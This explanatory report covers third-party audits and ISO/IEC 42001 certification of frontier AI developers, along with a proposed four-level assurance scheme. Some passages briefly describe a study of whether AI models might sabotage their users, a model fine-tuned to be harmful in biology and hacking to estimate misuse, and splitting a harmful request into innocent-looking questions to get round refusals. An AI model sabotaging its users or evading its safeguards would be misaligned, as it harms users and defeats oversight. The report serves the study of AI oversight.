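# Third-Party Audits and Certified Management Systems for Frontier AI Safety

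## How certification and third-party audits work

A third-party audit is an examination of an organisation by someone independent of both the organisation and its customers. Since the 1980s, companies have bought such audits to show that they manage quality, pollution or workplace safety systematically. A company that passes usually gets a certificate, which it can show to customers, banks and regulators.

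Frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, do most of the checking of their own safety work. Governments, researchers and some of the developers want outsiders to check it too, but they disagree about who should do it and how much access they should have. Some would certify a developer's management, much as auditors certify a factory's. Others want deeper audits with access to confidential material. Still others would have governments license private verifiers, or would leave the job to state inspectors. All of them argue from the record of older industries, so it helps to know how an ordinary factory gets certified.

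### From standard to certificate

Certification starts with a management system standard, which specifies how an organisation must set goals, assign duties, keep records and correct faults, but not what results it must reach. The best-known of these standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO publishes the standards but does not inspect companies or award certificates, as Anda Bologa points out in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

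Certification bodies, such as DNV and TÜV NORD, audit an organisation against a standard and issue the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for their competence, consistency and impartiality, and classes all management system certification as a third-party activity (ISO/IEC, 2015). An accreditation body, typically one per country, checks certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and can suspend them. In January 2026, the British accreditation body UKAS accredited the British Standards Institution to certify firms against ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for AI.

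Accreditation bodies, at the top of the system, recognise each other's work. Two international associations used to run this recognition, one for certification and one for laboratories. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) announced that it had taken over from both on 1 January 2026, with a single recognition arrangement. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* gives the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". For example, a buyer in Brazil can rely on a certificate from a Korean certification body because the Brazilian and Korean accreditation bodies have both joined the arrangement.

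The factory pays the certification body for the audit days and the certificate. The certification body pays the accreditation body to assess it, and accreditation bodies pay fees to the international association. The people who rely on the certificate (the customer, the neighbour downstream, the regulator) generally don't pay the auditor or have a contract with it.

Companies pay the certification bodies that audit them, and many clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 address the resulting conflict of interest. The Philippine Accreditation Bureau's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021) presents the rules as a questionnaire for certification bodies. A certification body may not sell management consultancy or carry out a certified client's internal audits. Staff who have advised a client may not take part in its audit for two years. The body must also review its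 sources of income and show that financial pressure does not compromise its judgement. These rules prevent some side deals, but the client still pays the certifier and can still move to another one.

### One factory, three years

A hypothetical electroplating plant discharges treated rinse water into a river. A carmaker wants its suppliers to be certified to ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, so the plant applies for certification.

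The plant has to build its management system before an auditor arrives. Top management signs an environmental policy. Staff list how the plant affects its surroundings, set objectives, write procedures, train people and carry out internal audits. ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2026), the current text of ISO 14001, bases the system on a loop called Plan-Do-Check-Act: set objectives and design processes to reach them, run the processes, measure and report, then improve.

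The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, in January 2027, an auditor reads the documents, talks to staff and checks whether internal audits and management reviews are under way. The works then receives a list of weak spots that could become formal findings later. Stage 2 takes place on site in March, on dates agreed beforehand. The auditors interview operators, watch the water treatment plant at work and check a sample of records. The rulebook requires the auditors to tell the client at the closing meeting that they saw only a sample.

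The auditors record two nonconformities, which are findings that the works does not meet a requirement of the standard. The first is that the works' own procedure requires a weekly test for metals in the outflow, but the technician responsible left in November and nobody took over. No tests were done for four months, and no one in management noticed. This is a major nonconformity, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 defines as one that affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. The second finding, two unsigned training records, is minor because it is a lapse with no sign that the system as a whole has stopped working.

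For each finding, the auditors must cite the exact requirement and the evidence. They may not suggest the cause or the remedy, because that would be consultancy and they would be auditing their own advice the next year. The works has to find the cause itself. It corrects the fault by restarting the tests. It also appoints a deputy for every monitoring task to prevent the fault from recurring, which auditors call corrective action.

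Before it grants a certificate, the certification body must verify that the remedy for the major finding works, but it only has to accept a plan for fixing the minor one. If it cannot verify the remedy for the major finding within six months of the last day of stage 2, it has to do stage 2 again. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. Suppose that person approves it on 1 June 2027.

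The certificate runs for three years. According to training slides from IAS (2021), an American accreditation body, surveillance audits take place in the first and second years after the certification decision, and a recertification audit takes place in the third, before the certificate expires. The auditors therefore return to the works by 1 June 2028 and again in 2029. These visits are shorter and cover internal audits, complaints, changes at the plant and the follow-up to earlier findings, including the two signatures. Oversight of the auditors is also lighter. PAB notes that the lead auditor's favourable conclusion is enough to maintain a certificate without further independent review, unless the auditors find a major nonconformity or something equally serious.

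The works is due for recertification in spring 2030. According to TÜV NORD's *Description of the certification procedure* (2026), the auditors will cover all requirements of the standard, and the audit, the checks on corrective action and the decision must all be complete before the old certificate runs out. If they are not, the certificate lapses, and the certification body has six months to finish the remaining steps and restore it. After that, the works needs at least a new stage 2 audit.

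Between those dates, the certification body suspends the certificate if the works persistently or seriously fails the requirements, or refuses to allow audits as often as the programme demands. The certificate is temporarily invalid during suspension, which seldom lasts longer than six months. If the works has not solved the problem by the deadline, the certification body withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part of the plant from its scope. Auditors can also visit at short notice or unannounced after a complaint.

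That list does not directly include polluting the river. The rulebook includes a note that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The auditors do assess whether the system can keep the works within the law, so a breach of its discharge permit matters as evidence. But the works could well keep its certificate after breaking its permit twice, if it caught both breaches and dealt with the causes. It should fail if it never tested its water, even if the water happened to be clean.

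### Standards for processes and standards for results

That outcome follows from ISO 14001 being a process standard, which sets how an organisation goes about its work and leaves the result to the organisation or the law. A performance standard would instead set a required result, such as a maximum concentration of zinc in milligrams per litre. The 2026 text of ISO 14001 states no environmental performance criteria and notes that two organisations doing similar things with different performance goals can both conform.

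Bell (1997), one of the lead negotiators for the United States, defends the decision to leave out performance levels in *The ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Standard*. He explains that ISO had told the drafting committee not to set them because a private body should not replace governments in that role. The standard is a framework for managing criteria that others set. For the same reason, it does not require full legal compliance at all times, which he thought many American plants could hardly achieve given the number and detail of American rules. The drafters also assumed good faith and spent no time on how a "bad actor" might abuse the text, because closing every loophole would have made the standard too expensive for small firms.

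Roht-Arriaza (1994), in *ISO 14,001 in the APEC Context*, identifies a weakness in the same design. Because each company picks its own goals, one that meets very lenient goals conforms at least as well as one that struggles to meet hard ones. In the version she examined, even "continual improvement" meant improving the management system rather than results. Some delegations tried to tie it to the best technology a company could afford, but the others refused.

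Bell and Roht-Arriaza disagree less than it seems. Bell says ISO 14001 works when someone else supplies the criteria, and Roht-Arriaza worries about places where nobody supplies or enforces them. On either view, a certificate is evidence that a company is managing its environmental impact, but a buyer has to look elsewhere to find out what goals the company is working toward.

ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, is older and has the same structure. It covers whether a company reliably delivers what it promised its customers. It sets no level of quality, so makers of cheap and expensive watches can both be certified. According to ISO (2026), more than one million organisations rely on it.

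The European Union's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS), which is also voluntary, puts more emphasis on results than ISO 14001 does. The Union created it by regulation in 1993, before ISO 14001 existed. As Roht-Arriaza describes the original version, a participating site had to improve its actual environmental performance, aiming to reduce its impacts to the level achievable through economically viable use of the best available technology. It also had to publish an environmental statement that gave figures on emissions, waste, raw materials, energy and water, and named the accredited verifier who had checked it. ISO 14001 required a company to publish only its environmental policy.

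Later versions of EMAS incorporated the requirements of ISO 14001 and kept EMAS's additional ones. Under the 2009 regulation, an organisation must show evidence that it complies with environmental law, and the national authority that keeps the register must satisfy itself that there is no evidence of a breach. Our electroplating works could pass its ISO audit with an open permit violation and a sound plan to fix it, but it could not expect to enter the EMAS register while the violation remained open.

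| | ISO 9001 | ISO 14001 | EMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Quality of products and services | Environmental effects | Environmental effects |
| Results | Company sets its own targets | Company sets its own targets | Company sets its own targets but must improve measured performance |
| Environmental law | Outside its subject | Commitment to comply, and a process for checking | Evidence of compliance |
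| Published figures | None required | None required | Environmental statement, checked by a verifier |
| Current edition | Sixth, September 2026 | Fourth, April 2026 | Regulation 1221/2009, annexes revised in 2017 and 2018 |

ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 are both moving to new editions. According to DNV, certificates to the 2015 edition of ISO 9001 remain valid through 30 September 2029, and the changeover for ISO 14001 is in May 2029. The new ISO 14001 still contains no performance criteria. Auditors can only write a nonconformity against a requirement, so they cannot write one for failing to reach a particular level of performance. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in ISO's promotional article that performance, and no longer process, is now "the defining measure". DNV, which has to audit against the new edition, calls the changes "quite moderate".

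### Kinds of check and degrees of confidence

People in AI policy use "evaluation", "verification", "audit" and "certification" loosely, which causes much confusion. Suppose a developer announces that its filter stops 95 percent of requests for help with making a biological weapon. An evaluation measures or judges something against a criterion, for example by sending the system a thousand such requests and counting the refusals. Verification establishes whether the developer's particular claim is true, including whether the tested filter is the one customers face. An audit is a wider and more systematic examination of evidence against set criteria. It might cover how the developer builds and tests all its filters, who reads the results and what happens when the results are bad. Certification is a formal statement, made after an audit, that the organisation meets a standard. Audits in AI usually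 do not lead to a certificate.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines two of these in its definition of a frontier AI audit: a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper reports that most third-party assessments now lack that access and use only public information and public products, and that developers who grant more access can heavily influence the timing, the scope and what gets published.

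In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party check, someone with a stake in the organisation, usually a customer, examines it, as when the carmaker sends its own engineers to the electroplating works. In a third-party check, the examiner has no such stake. Under ISO 14001, a company may declare that it conforms, ask its customers to confirm this, have an outsider confirm its declaration, or seek full certification. A company that says "We follow ISO 14001" may have done any of these. A developer that tests its own model before release is doing a first-party check, however good the tests are.

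Audits also differ in how sure the auditor is of the conclusion. Accountants have standard terms for this, which they also use for reports on emissions and other non-financial matters. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to a low level, and states positively that the figures are fairly stated. Limited assurance takes less work, mostly questions to staff and comparisons between figures, and the auditor states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the figures are wrong. If our works published its zinc discharges, an auditor giving limited assurance might ask the plant manager about them and compare them with last year's. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also go back to the laboratory reports, recalculate the totals and check the calibration of the meters. Even reasonable assurance falls short of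 certainty, and a capable liar may deceive the auditor in either case. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar grading for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit gives.

### What there is to audit at an AI developer

Auditing a frontier developer means examining the series of decisions it makes about each model, since it has no physical discharge to sample. Most of the large developers have written down how they intend to make those decisions.

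The written part is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and which safeguards each capability level requires. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The usual concerns are help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can speed up AI research. Under a typical rule, a model that could give real help to a novice trying to make a known pathogen may not be released without specified protections.

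Capability tests must then establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. Testers ask it exam-style questions, give it hacking exercises, or compare how people perform with and without it. An auditor would want to know whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's capabilities, and whether they tested the version that was later sold.

If a model crosses a risk threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters inputs and outputs, watches for suspicious accounts, and may restrict the riskiest functions to vetted customers. Filters are of no use once someone has stolen the model, so the developer also has to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from outside hackers and from its own staff.

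Someone at the developer next reviews the test results and the case for the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. This is perhaps the most revealing step for an auditor, because commercial pressure can conflict with the written policy, and minutes and emails would show who knew what at the time. Developers also decide when to start using new models internally, sometimes months before public release. Brundage and colleagues insist that audits cover this internal use, since a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

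When a safeguard fails or a model does something it should not, incident reporting requires the developer to record what happened, find the cause, tell whoever needs to know and change its practice in response.

Audits of AI safety frameworks follow much the same pattern as ISO 14001 audits and share their main weakness. The developer writes its own framework and sets its own limits. Where the law sets none, an auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its policy will pass a lax policy as readily as a strict one. The auditor could instead assess whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. However, while zinc in a river can be measured by a laboratory method and compared with a limit value, most of the dangers in a safety framework have no agreed equivalent of either yet.

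## The case for certifying developers' management systems

Supporters of certification argue that the lack of agreed measurements is a reason to begin with management. Even if nobody can yet say how much biological knowledge in a model is too much, an outsider can check whether a developer has decided which risks it will accept, put someone in charge of them, run its tests and acted on the results.

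Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory behind this in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), long before anyone applied it to AI developers. They argued that a regulator can intervene when a company plans, when it acts or when the results appear. A rule about acting might prescribe one type of filter for every chimney, which makes sense if the chimneys are alike. A rule about results, such as a limit on zinc in a river, requires a regulator who can measure whether companies comply. Where companies differ widely and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer thought regulators should instead require companies to find their own hazards, choose controls and check that the controls work. Food safety was one of their examples. No inspector can test every fillet at a fish-processing plant, and the staff know better than an inspector where bacteria could get in.

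AI seems to meet both conditions. *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), by Coglianese and Colton Crum, argues that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed guardrails. It favors flexible management duties, which it compares to a leash that gives a dog room to explore but requires a person to hold the other end.

Both works concern duties that a government imposes and oversees. Coglianese and Lazer saw that a company making its own plans may serve its own interests rather than the public's. ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, is voluntary, so the theory supports the kind of requirements in the standard better than it supports leaving customers and hired auditors to enforce them.

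Standards bodies and certifiers add practical arguments. Certification bodies and accreditors already do this work for quality, pollution and information security, so nobody has to build a new inspectorate. A developer that sells in both India and Europe can also work to one set of requirements, ISO/IEC 42001, even though AI laws differ between countries. India adopted the standard word for word in July 2024, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024). Europe has also made it a European standard, which Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2026), published in May 2026.

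The claim that management standards can keep up with fast-changing technology is probably the most persuasive for AI. IEC (2023), the electrical standards body that issued the standard jointly with ISO, recommends it for a "rapidly changing field of technology". A duty to test a system before release still makes sense when chatbots turn into agents that operate computers, while a duty to run a particular set of exam questions would already be out of date. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, told CEPA that rigid regimes such as the EU's AI Act struggle to keep up, while standards gave his company a structure for managing risk.

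### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Suppose a developer preparing a model that can plan laboratory experiments wants its management system certified. It starts by identifying its context, meaning whether it develops, sells or uses AI systems, which laws apply, and what customers and other affected people expect. It then sets the system's boundary, known as the scope.

The developer chooses that scope. If it covers only part of a company, the standard defines "organization" as that part and "top management" as the people who direct it. A developer could therefore get a certificate for one chat product with the commitment of that product's head and no involvement from the chief executive.

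Top management must adopt an AI policy, provide resources and give someone the authority to keep the system in line with the standard. It must also appoint someone to report on how the system performs.

The developer must next write criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then assesses how each risk could affect the company, individuals and society, estimates the likelihood where it can, and compares the result with its criteria. Repeating the assessment should give consistent and comparable results. A separate impact assessment covers the consequences of deployment, including "foreseeable misuse", so the developer would almost certainly have to consider that a customer might ask for help with a pathogen. It must repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes.

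The developer then chooses controls, which are measures to limit risks. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine areas.

| Area | Number of controls | What one of the controls requires |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the computing resources behind a system |
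| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess and document possible effects on society |
| Life cycle | 9 | Define how to test a system and the criteria for using those tests |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for outsiders | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Keep the use of a system within its intended purpose |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Allocate responsibilities between the parties |

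None of the 38 controls is compulsory in every case. The developer compares its own controls with the list and writes a statement of applicability explaining why it included or excluded each one. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept any remaining risk. A further annex gives advice on each control. For reporting concerns, it recommends anonymous channels, investigators with real powers and protection from reprisals. Companies don't have to justify not following this advice.

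As at the electroplating works, the developer monitors its controls, audits itself, reports the results to top management and corrects what went wrong. Internal audits must cover the company's own requirements for its AI management system as well as those of the standard. This makes certification a partial check on voluntary promises. If the developer's procedures require a biology test before every release and a team skips it for a small update, an outside auditor can record a nonconformity. The developer must then find out why the team skipped the test. Without the audit, only the team and its manager might know about the lapse. The auditor will catch it only if the procedure is within scope and the sample includes that update.

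### Who checks the certifiers

An auditor who knows factories may not know what to ask a team that trains language models. ISO and IEC addressed this in July 2025 with ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for certification bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, explains that a new certification market needs specific criteria for auditors' competence. BSI has a stake in that market because it sells the standard and certifies companies.

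The new standard (ISO/IEC, 2025) keeps the general rules on impartiality and adds provisions on conflicts of interest. It sets generic and specific requirements for technical competence and covers how staff demonstrate their knowledge and experience. It also has rules for using outside technical experts, conducting remote audits and suspending certificates. A binding annex covers audit time, and a second annex gives worked examples. Without rules on audit time, a certifier could win business by promising a shorter audit.

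Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as a checklist for assessing certifiers. Joe Sigman, an auditor at the American certification body Schellman, explains in *ISO 42001* (2025) that the accreditation body watches the certifier carry out an audit and reviews its methods and the competence of its teams. It repeats the process every year. The certifiers' claim to be more trustworthy than other assessors rests mainly on this oversight by a body that can take away their business.

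Sigman also says that stage 1 typically takes one or two days and that stage 2 takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope. That is enough time to read procedures, interview staff and follow a sample of decisions through the records. It leaves little time to test a frontier model independently, which the standard does not require auditors to do.

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, and accredited certifiers often complain about this. Sigman recalls that, before the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 was out, one organisation claimed to be the first certified to it. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, makes a similar complaint about the White House Accord of September 2026, in which large AI companies pledged to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires and how to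 handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Customers might then take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as Desai discloses in her article, and would gain if accreditation became a requirement. Her example still shows a real difference, since the rules for accredited certifiers forbid them to sell management consultancy and the accord has no comparable rule for its assessors.

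Desai also concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are qualified to assess everything, which weakens the case for relying on certifiers alone. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, she writes, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. She welcomes a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents. The offering combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. ISO/IEC 42006 allows for a similar combination, because a product certification scheme can use a management system certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice.

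### Which developers hold certificates

CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but not Meta or xAI. The certificates differ considerably in scope, and little public information is available for some of the companies.

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman issued it under accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. The announcement describes policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems, but it does not list the models, teams or decisions the certificate covers. Anthropic refers readers to its Trust Center for the certificate itself. A support page for Anthropic's commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the company's credentials and directs users of its consumer products elsewhere.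 The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), dated 21 October 2025, lists the standard but gives no scope.

OpenAI's status is less clear. Under the heading "Our accreditations", OpenAI states that it maintains an ISO/IEC 42001 management system covering its consumer and business AI products and models. For the information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, the same page uses the word "certifications". The difference in wording matters because a company can maintain a management system without a certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of products and audit programmes updated in July, and its *Trust Portal* both list several other standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. CEPA's report that OpenAI holds a certificate may well be right, but neither of those two pages gives a certifier or starting date that would confirm it.

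Microsoft's certification has the clearest scope. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* (2026) reports that an independent auditor first certified Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, its assistants for office work, in March 2025. The 2026 audit produced no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement. Microsoft also added Copilot Studio, expanding the scope from two AI systems to three. A clean result could reflect a well-run system or an audit that wasn't very thorough, and outsiders can't tell which from the result alone.

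Gauthier and Leist explain in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate, also from Schellman, covers the management system for its Granite language models. CEPA reports that AWS and Google hold certificates for parts of their AI operations but does not specify which parts.

Anthropic's certificate and Microsoft's first one predate ISO/IEC 42006, which sets specific competence rules for certifiers of AI management systems. Later audits can apply those rules.

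### Training, internal use and dangerous capabilities

ISO/IEC 42001 can cover model training, since it applies to organisations that develop AI and its controls deal with data, design records and testing. Whether a particular certificate covers training depends on its scope. IBM's certificate extends to a family of models, and OpenAI's description of its management system mentions models as well as products. Microsoft's certificate covers assistants that run on GPT-5 by default and can also use Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft reviews the security and privacy of outside model providers before it integrates their models, but its certificate concerns how it manages the assistants. OpenAI was responsible for training GPT-5.

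The scope could also include internal use, since the standard applies to organisations that use AI. If a developer put an unreleased model in scope, it would have to assess the effects of its own engineers' work with that model. But it may limit the scope to its commercial products. None of the companies' public descriptions mentions unreleased models that staff use internally.

The case for certification is weakest for decisions about dangerous capabilities. None of the standard's requirements or its 38 controls mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or a level of capability at which a developer must stop. A developer could include its safety framework in the management system, and auditors could then check whether it followed the framework. Anthropic says its certificate builds on existing work that includes its Responsible Scaling Policy, but this doesn't show that Schellman examined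 any decision made under the policy. No other developer's public description shows that its auditors examined such decisions either.

### The European quality-management standard

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to run a quality management system. In July 2026 the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC published a standard for how providers organise and document such a quality management system. Once the European Commission formally recognises the standard, companies that follow it will gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities will start by assuming that they meet the legal requirements it covers.

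The Commission had not yet recognised the European standard when CEPA wrote about it. The Union has also postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is no substitute for the European standard, because it covers AI management in general rather than particular legal duties. CEPA expects large companies to adopt both standards and small ones to struggle with the cost.

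The European standard has limited reach for frontier developers because the AI Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter. A developer needs this quality management system only if it also provides a high-risk system. Its design is still close to what Bell wanted for ISO 14001, with public law supplying the requirements.

### The missing risk threshold

Roht-Arriaza objected that ISO 14001 lets companies pick their own goals, and the objection also applies to ISO/IEC 42001. A developer could decide to tolerate a substantial chance of catastrophe, document the decision, have its managers approve it, and still pass the audit.

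The standard's defenders answer much as Bell did, by leaving it to the law to set limits. Sigman accepts that certification does not guarantee compliance with any AI law, but he argues that such laws should inform the requirements a company builds into its management system. The standard allows for this, because a certified company must identify the legal requirements that apply to it and commit to meeting them. If a government set a limit on what a model may do, auditors could check whether a developer had procedures for staying within it. Even without such a law, written criteria make it harder for managers to quietly change a limit after a bad test result.

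This is a good answer where a law exists. Without a law, its strength depends on who can see the criteria. The standard requires companies to keep records of their risk assessments but not to publish them, so the company and its certifier could be the only ones who know that a policy is unusually tolerant of risk.

Developers' safety frameworks already contain some form of threshold, and some researchers want to connect these frameworks to international standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with risk management standards. It concentrates on general standards such as ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI, and mostly leaves aside ISO/IEC 42001. The comparison is still relevant to certification because ISO/IEC 42001 refers users to ISO/IEC 23894 for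 guidance on risk.

The frameworks and the risk standards fill gaps in each other. The frameworks set thresholds for specific dangers and often provide for outside testing, which risk standards rarely mention. But they tend not to explain why a threshold is set where it is, or how a test score translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Most also don't address whether the people responsible will have enough resources. The standards require reasons for risk criteria and a systematic search for hazards, but they are abstract, and their drafters did not have frontier AI in mind.

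Developers' policies usually set a threshold for models that could help a novice make a known pathogen. Ziosi and colleagues would have the developer justify that threshold and relate it to how likely an attack is and how many people it might harm. The developer would then assess whether its filters work and how much risk remains with them in place. It would also decide beforehand what each result could lead to, such as release, stronger safeguards or a halt to development. An auditor could check each step, and a developer could no longer satisfy the auditor just by following its own policy to the letter.

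The proposal somewhat weakens the argument about speed. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and developers revise their frameworks far more often. A standard that named particular capabilities or test scores would become outdated as quickly as the technical rules that supporters of certification criticise. The memo's recommendations mostly avoid this problem by calling for justified thresholds and leaving others to set the numbers.

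Some developers now want more agreement on the numbers as well. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, calls for national and international frontier standards that complement each other, with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. Without common measurements, an auditor can fault a developer for giving no reasons for its threshold but has little basis for finding the threshold too high.

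## The case for deep audits of the whole developer

A certificate for a developer's management system does not show whether its safeguards work or whether the auditors saw the riskiest parts of the company. Brundage and colleagues want audits that answer both questions. Auditors would test a developer's models, read its internal documents, interview its staff and judge the company as a whole. Brundage's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could expect more work if developers agreed to such audits.

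The paper treats access to confidential material as unavoidable. A developer may use its most capable model only internally, or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails, and nobody can learn about either by testing the public product. Developers cannot safely publish everything, because details of how a model could help with a weapon might reach people who want one. Someone independent therefore has to read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

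### How a correct audit can mislead

The argument for auditing the company rather than one model is based on what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a conclusion about the whole from a sound finding about a part.

Portfolio blindness comes from auditing only a developer's most visible or best-behaved system. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a public chatbot has good filters, but the developer's engineers use a stronger research model with wider permissions and no filters. It would be wrong to apply the finding about the chatbot to the developer as a whole.

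Configuration drift mostly happens after the audit. For example, an auditor tests a model in March, and in April the developer lets it run code and loosens a filter. The underlying model is the same, but customers now have a system the auditor never tested.

Parts that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack but still answer ten innocent-looking questions that together amount to a plan, or do the work piece by piece when a program chains its outputs together. Assessing the model alone can also overstate the risk, because a model with alarming abilities may be fairly safe behind strong controls.

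Finally, security measures that protect one part of a developer may not protect another. A developer might protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but keep its model weights on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could avoid all three. According to the paper, at least two frontier developers have already lost AI research secrets to theft.

To avoid these errors, auditors would examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. A developer that can't account for much of its computing power may not know what its own staff are running, or it may be hiding a training run. Auditors would examine governance to decide how far to trust everything else, since anyone reading a safety report needs to know who wrote it and under what pressure.

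Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer picks the scope and the certificate lasts three years. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to state the assumptions they relied on to treat the audited part as representative of the company. Findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed. Auditors might review governance once or twice a year and reassess models after each major training run, release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would track fast-changing details such as filter settings.

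### Four levels of assurance

Few developers would accept all of this at once, and much of it isn't possible yet. The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) therefore start from what auditors can already do. In the table, black-box access means sending a model prompts and reading its answers, grey-box access adds access to some of its internals, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

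| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Grey-box to key systems; safety documents, decision records, samples of logs; interviews across departments | White-box to all models; any system, process or decision | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice site inspections |
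| Methods | Tests for dangerous capabilities; brief red-teaming; document review | Repeating some of the developer's tests; checking that the audited model is the deployed one; comparing decisions with policy | Constant automated monitoring; study of models' internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
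| Can miss | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware | Entirely new ways of evading checks |
| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Possible now | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The biggest practical change is between the first two levels. An AAL-1 auditor relies largely on the company's own account of how it operates. After three weeks of testing, the auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, and could report that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Both assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, and auditors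 begin to drop that assumption only at AAL-3.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They intend AAL-4 for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat. Their dates for the upper levels look optimistic, because they depend on large investments starting soon, and Brundage and colleagues themselves say that today AAL-3 is at least very difficult and AAL-4 is infeasible.

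### The first reviews

The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In that report, published in 2025, Anthropic assessed whether its models might undermine the people using them in ways that could lead to a catastrophe, and rated the risk as very low but not negligible. METR agreed with the rating but had reservations about parts of the argument. Its review gave outsiders a second opinion on Anthropic's reasoning about one kind of risk, but did not assess how Anthropic guards its weights or decides on releases.

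Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had trained a version to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. The experts examined this method, but OpenAI ran the experiments. A mistake would have been hard to fix, since a developer can't add filters to copies people have already downloaded. Brundage and colleagues mostly exclude such open-weight models from their scheme because the risks and controls are so different.

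In both cases, the outsiders started from the developer's own analysis. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessment similarly, as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. That is useful, but an auditor who only checks claims will not find a risk that the developer never mentioned.

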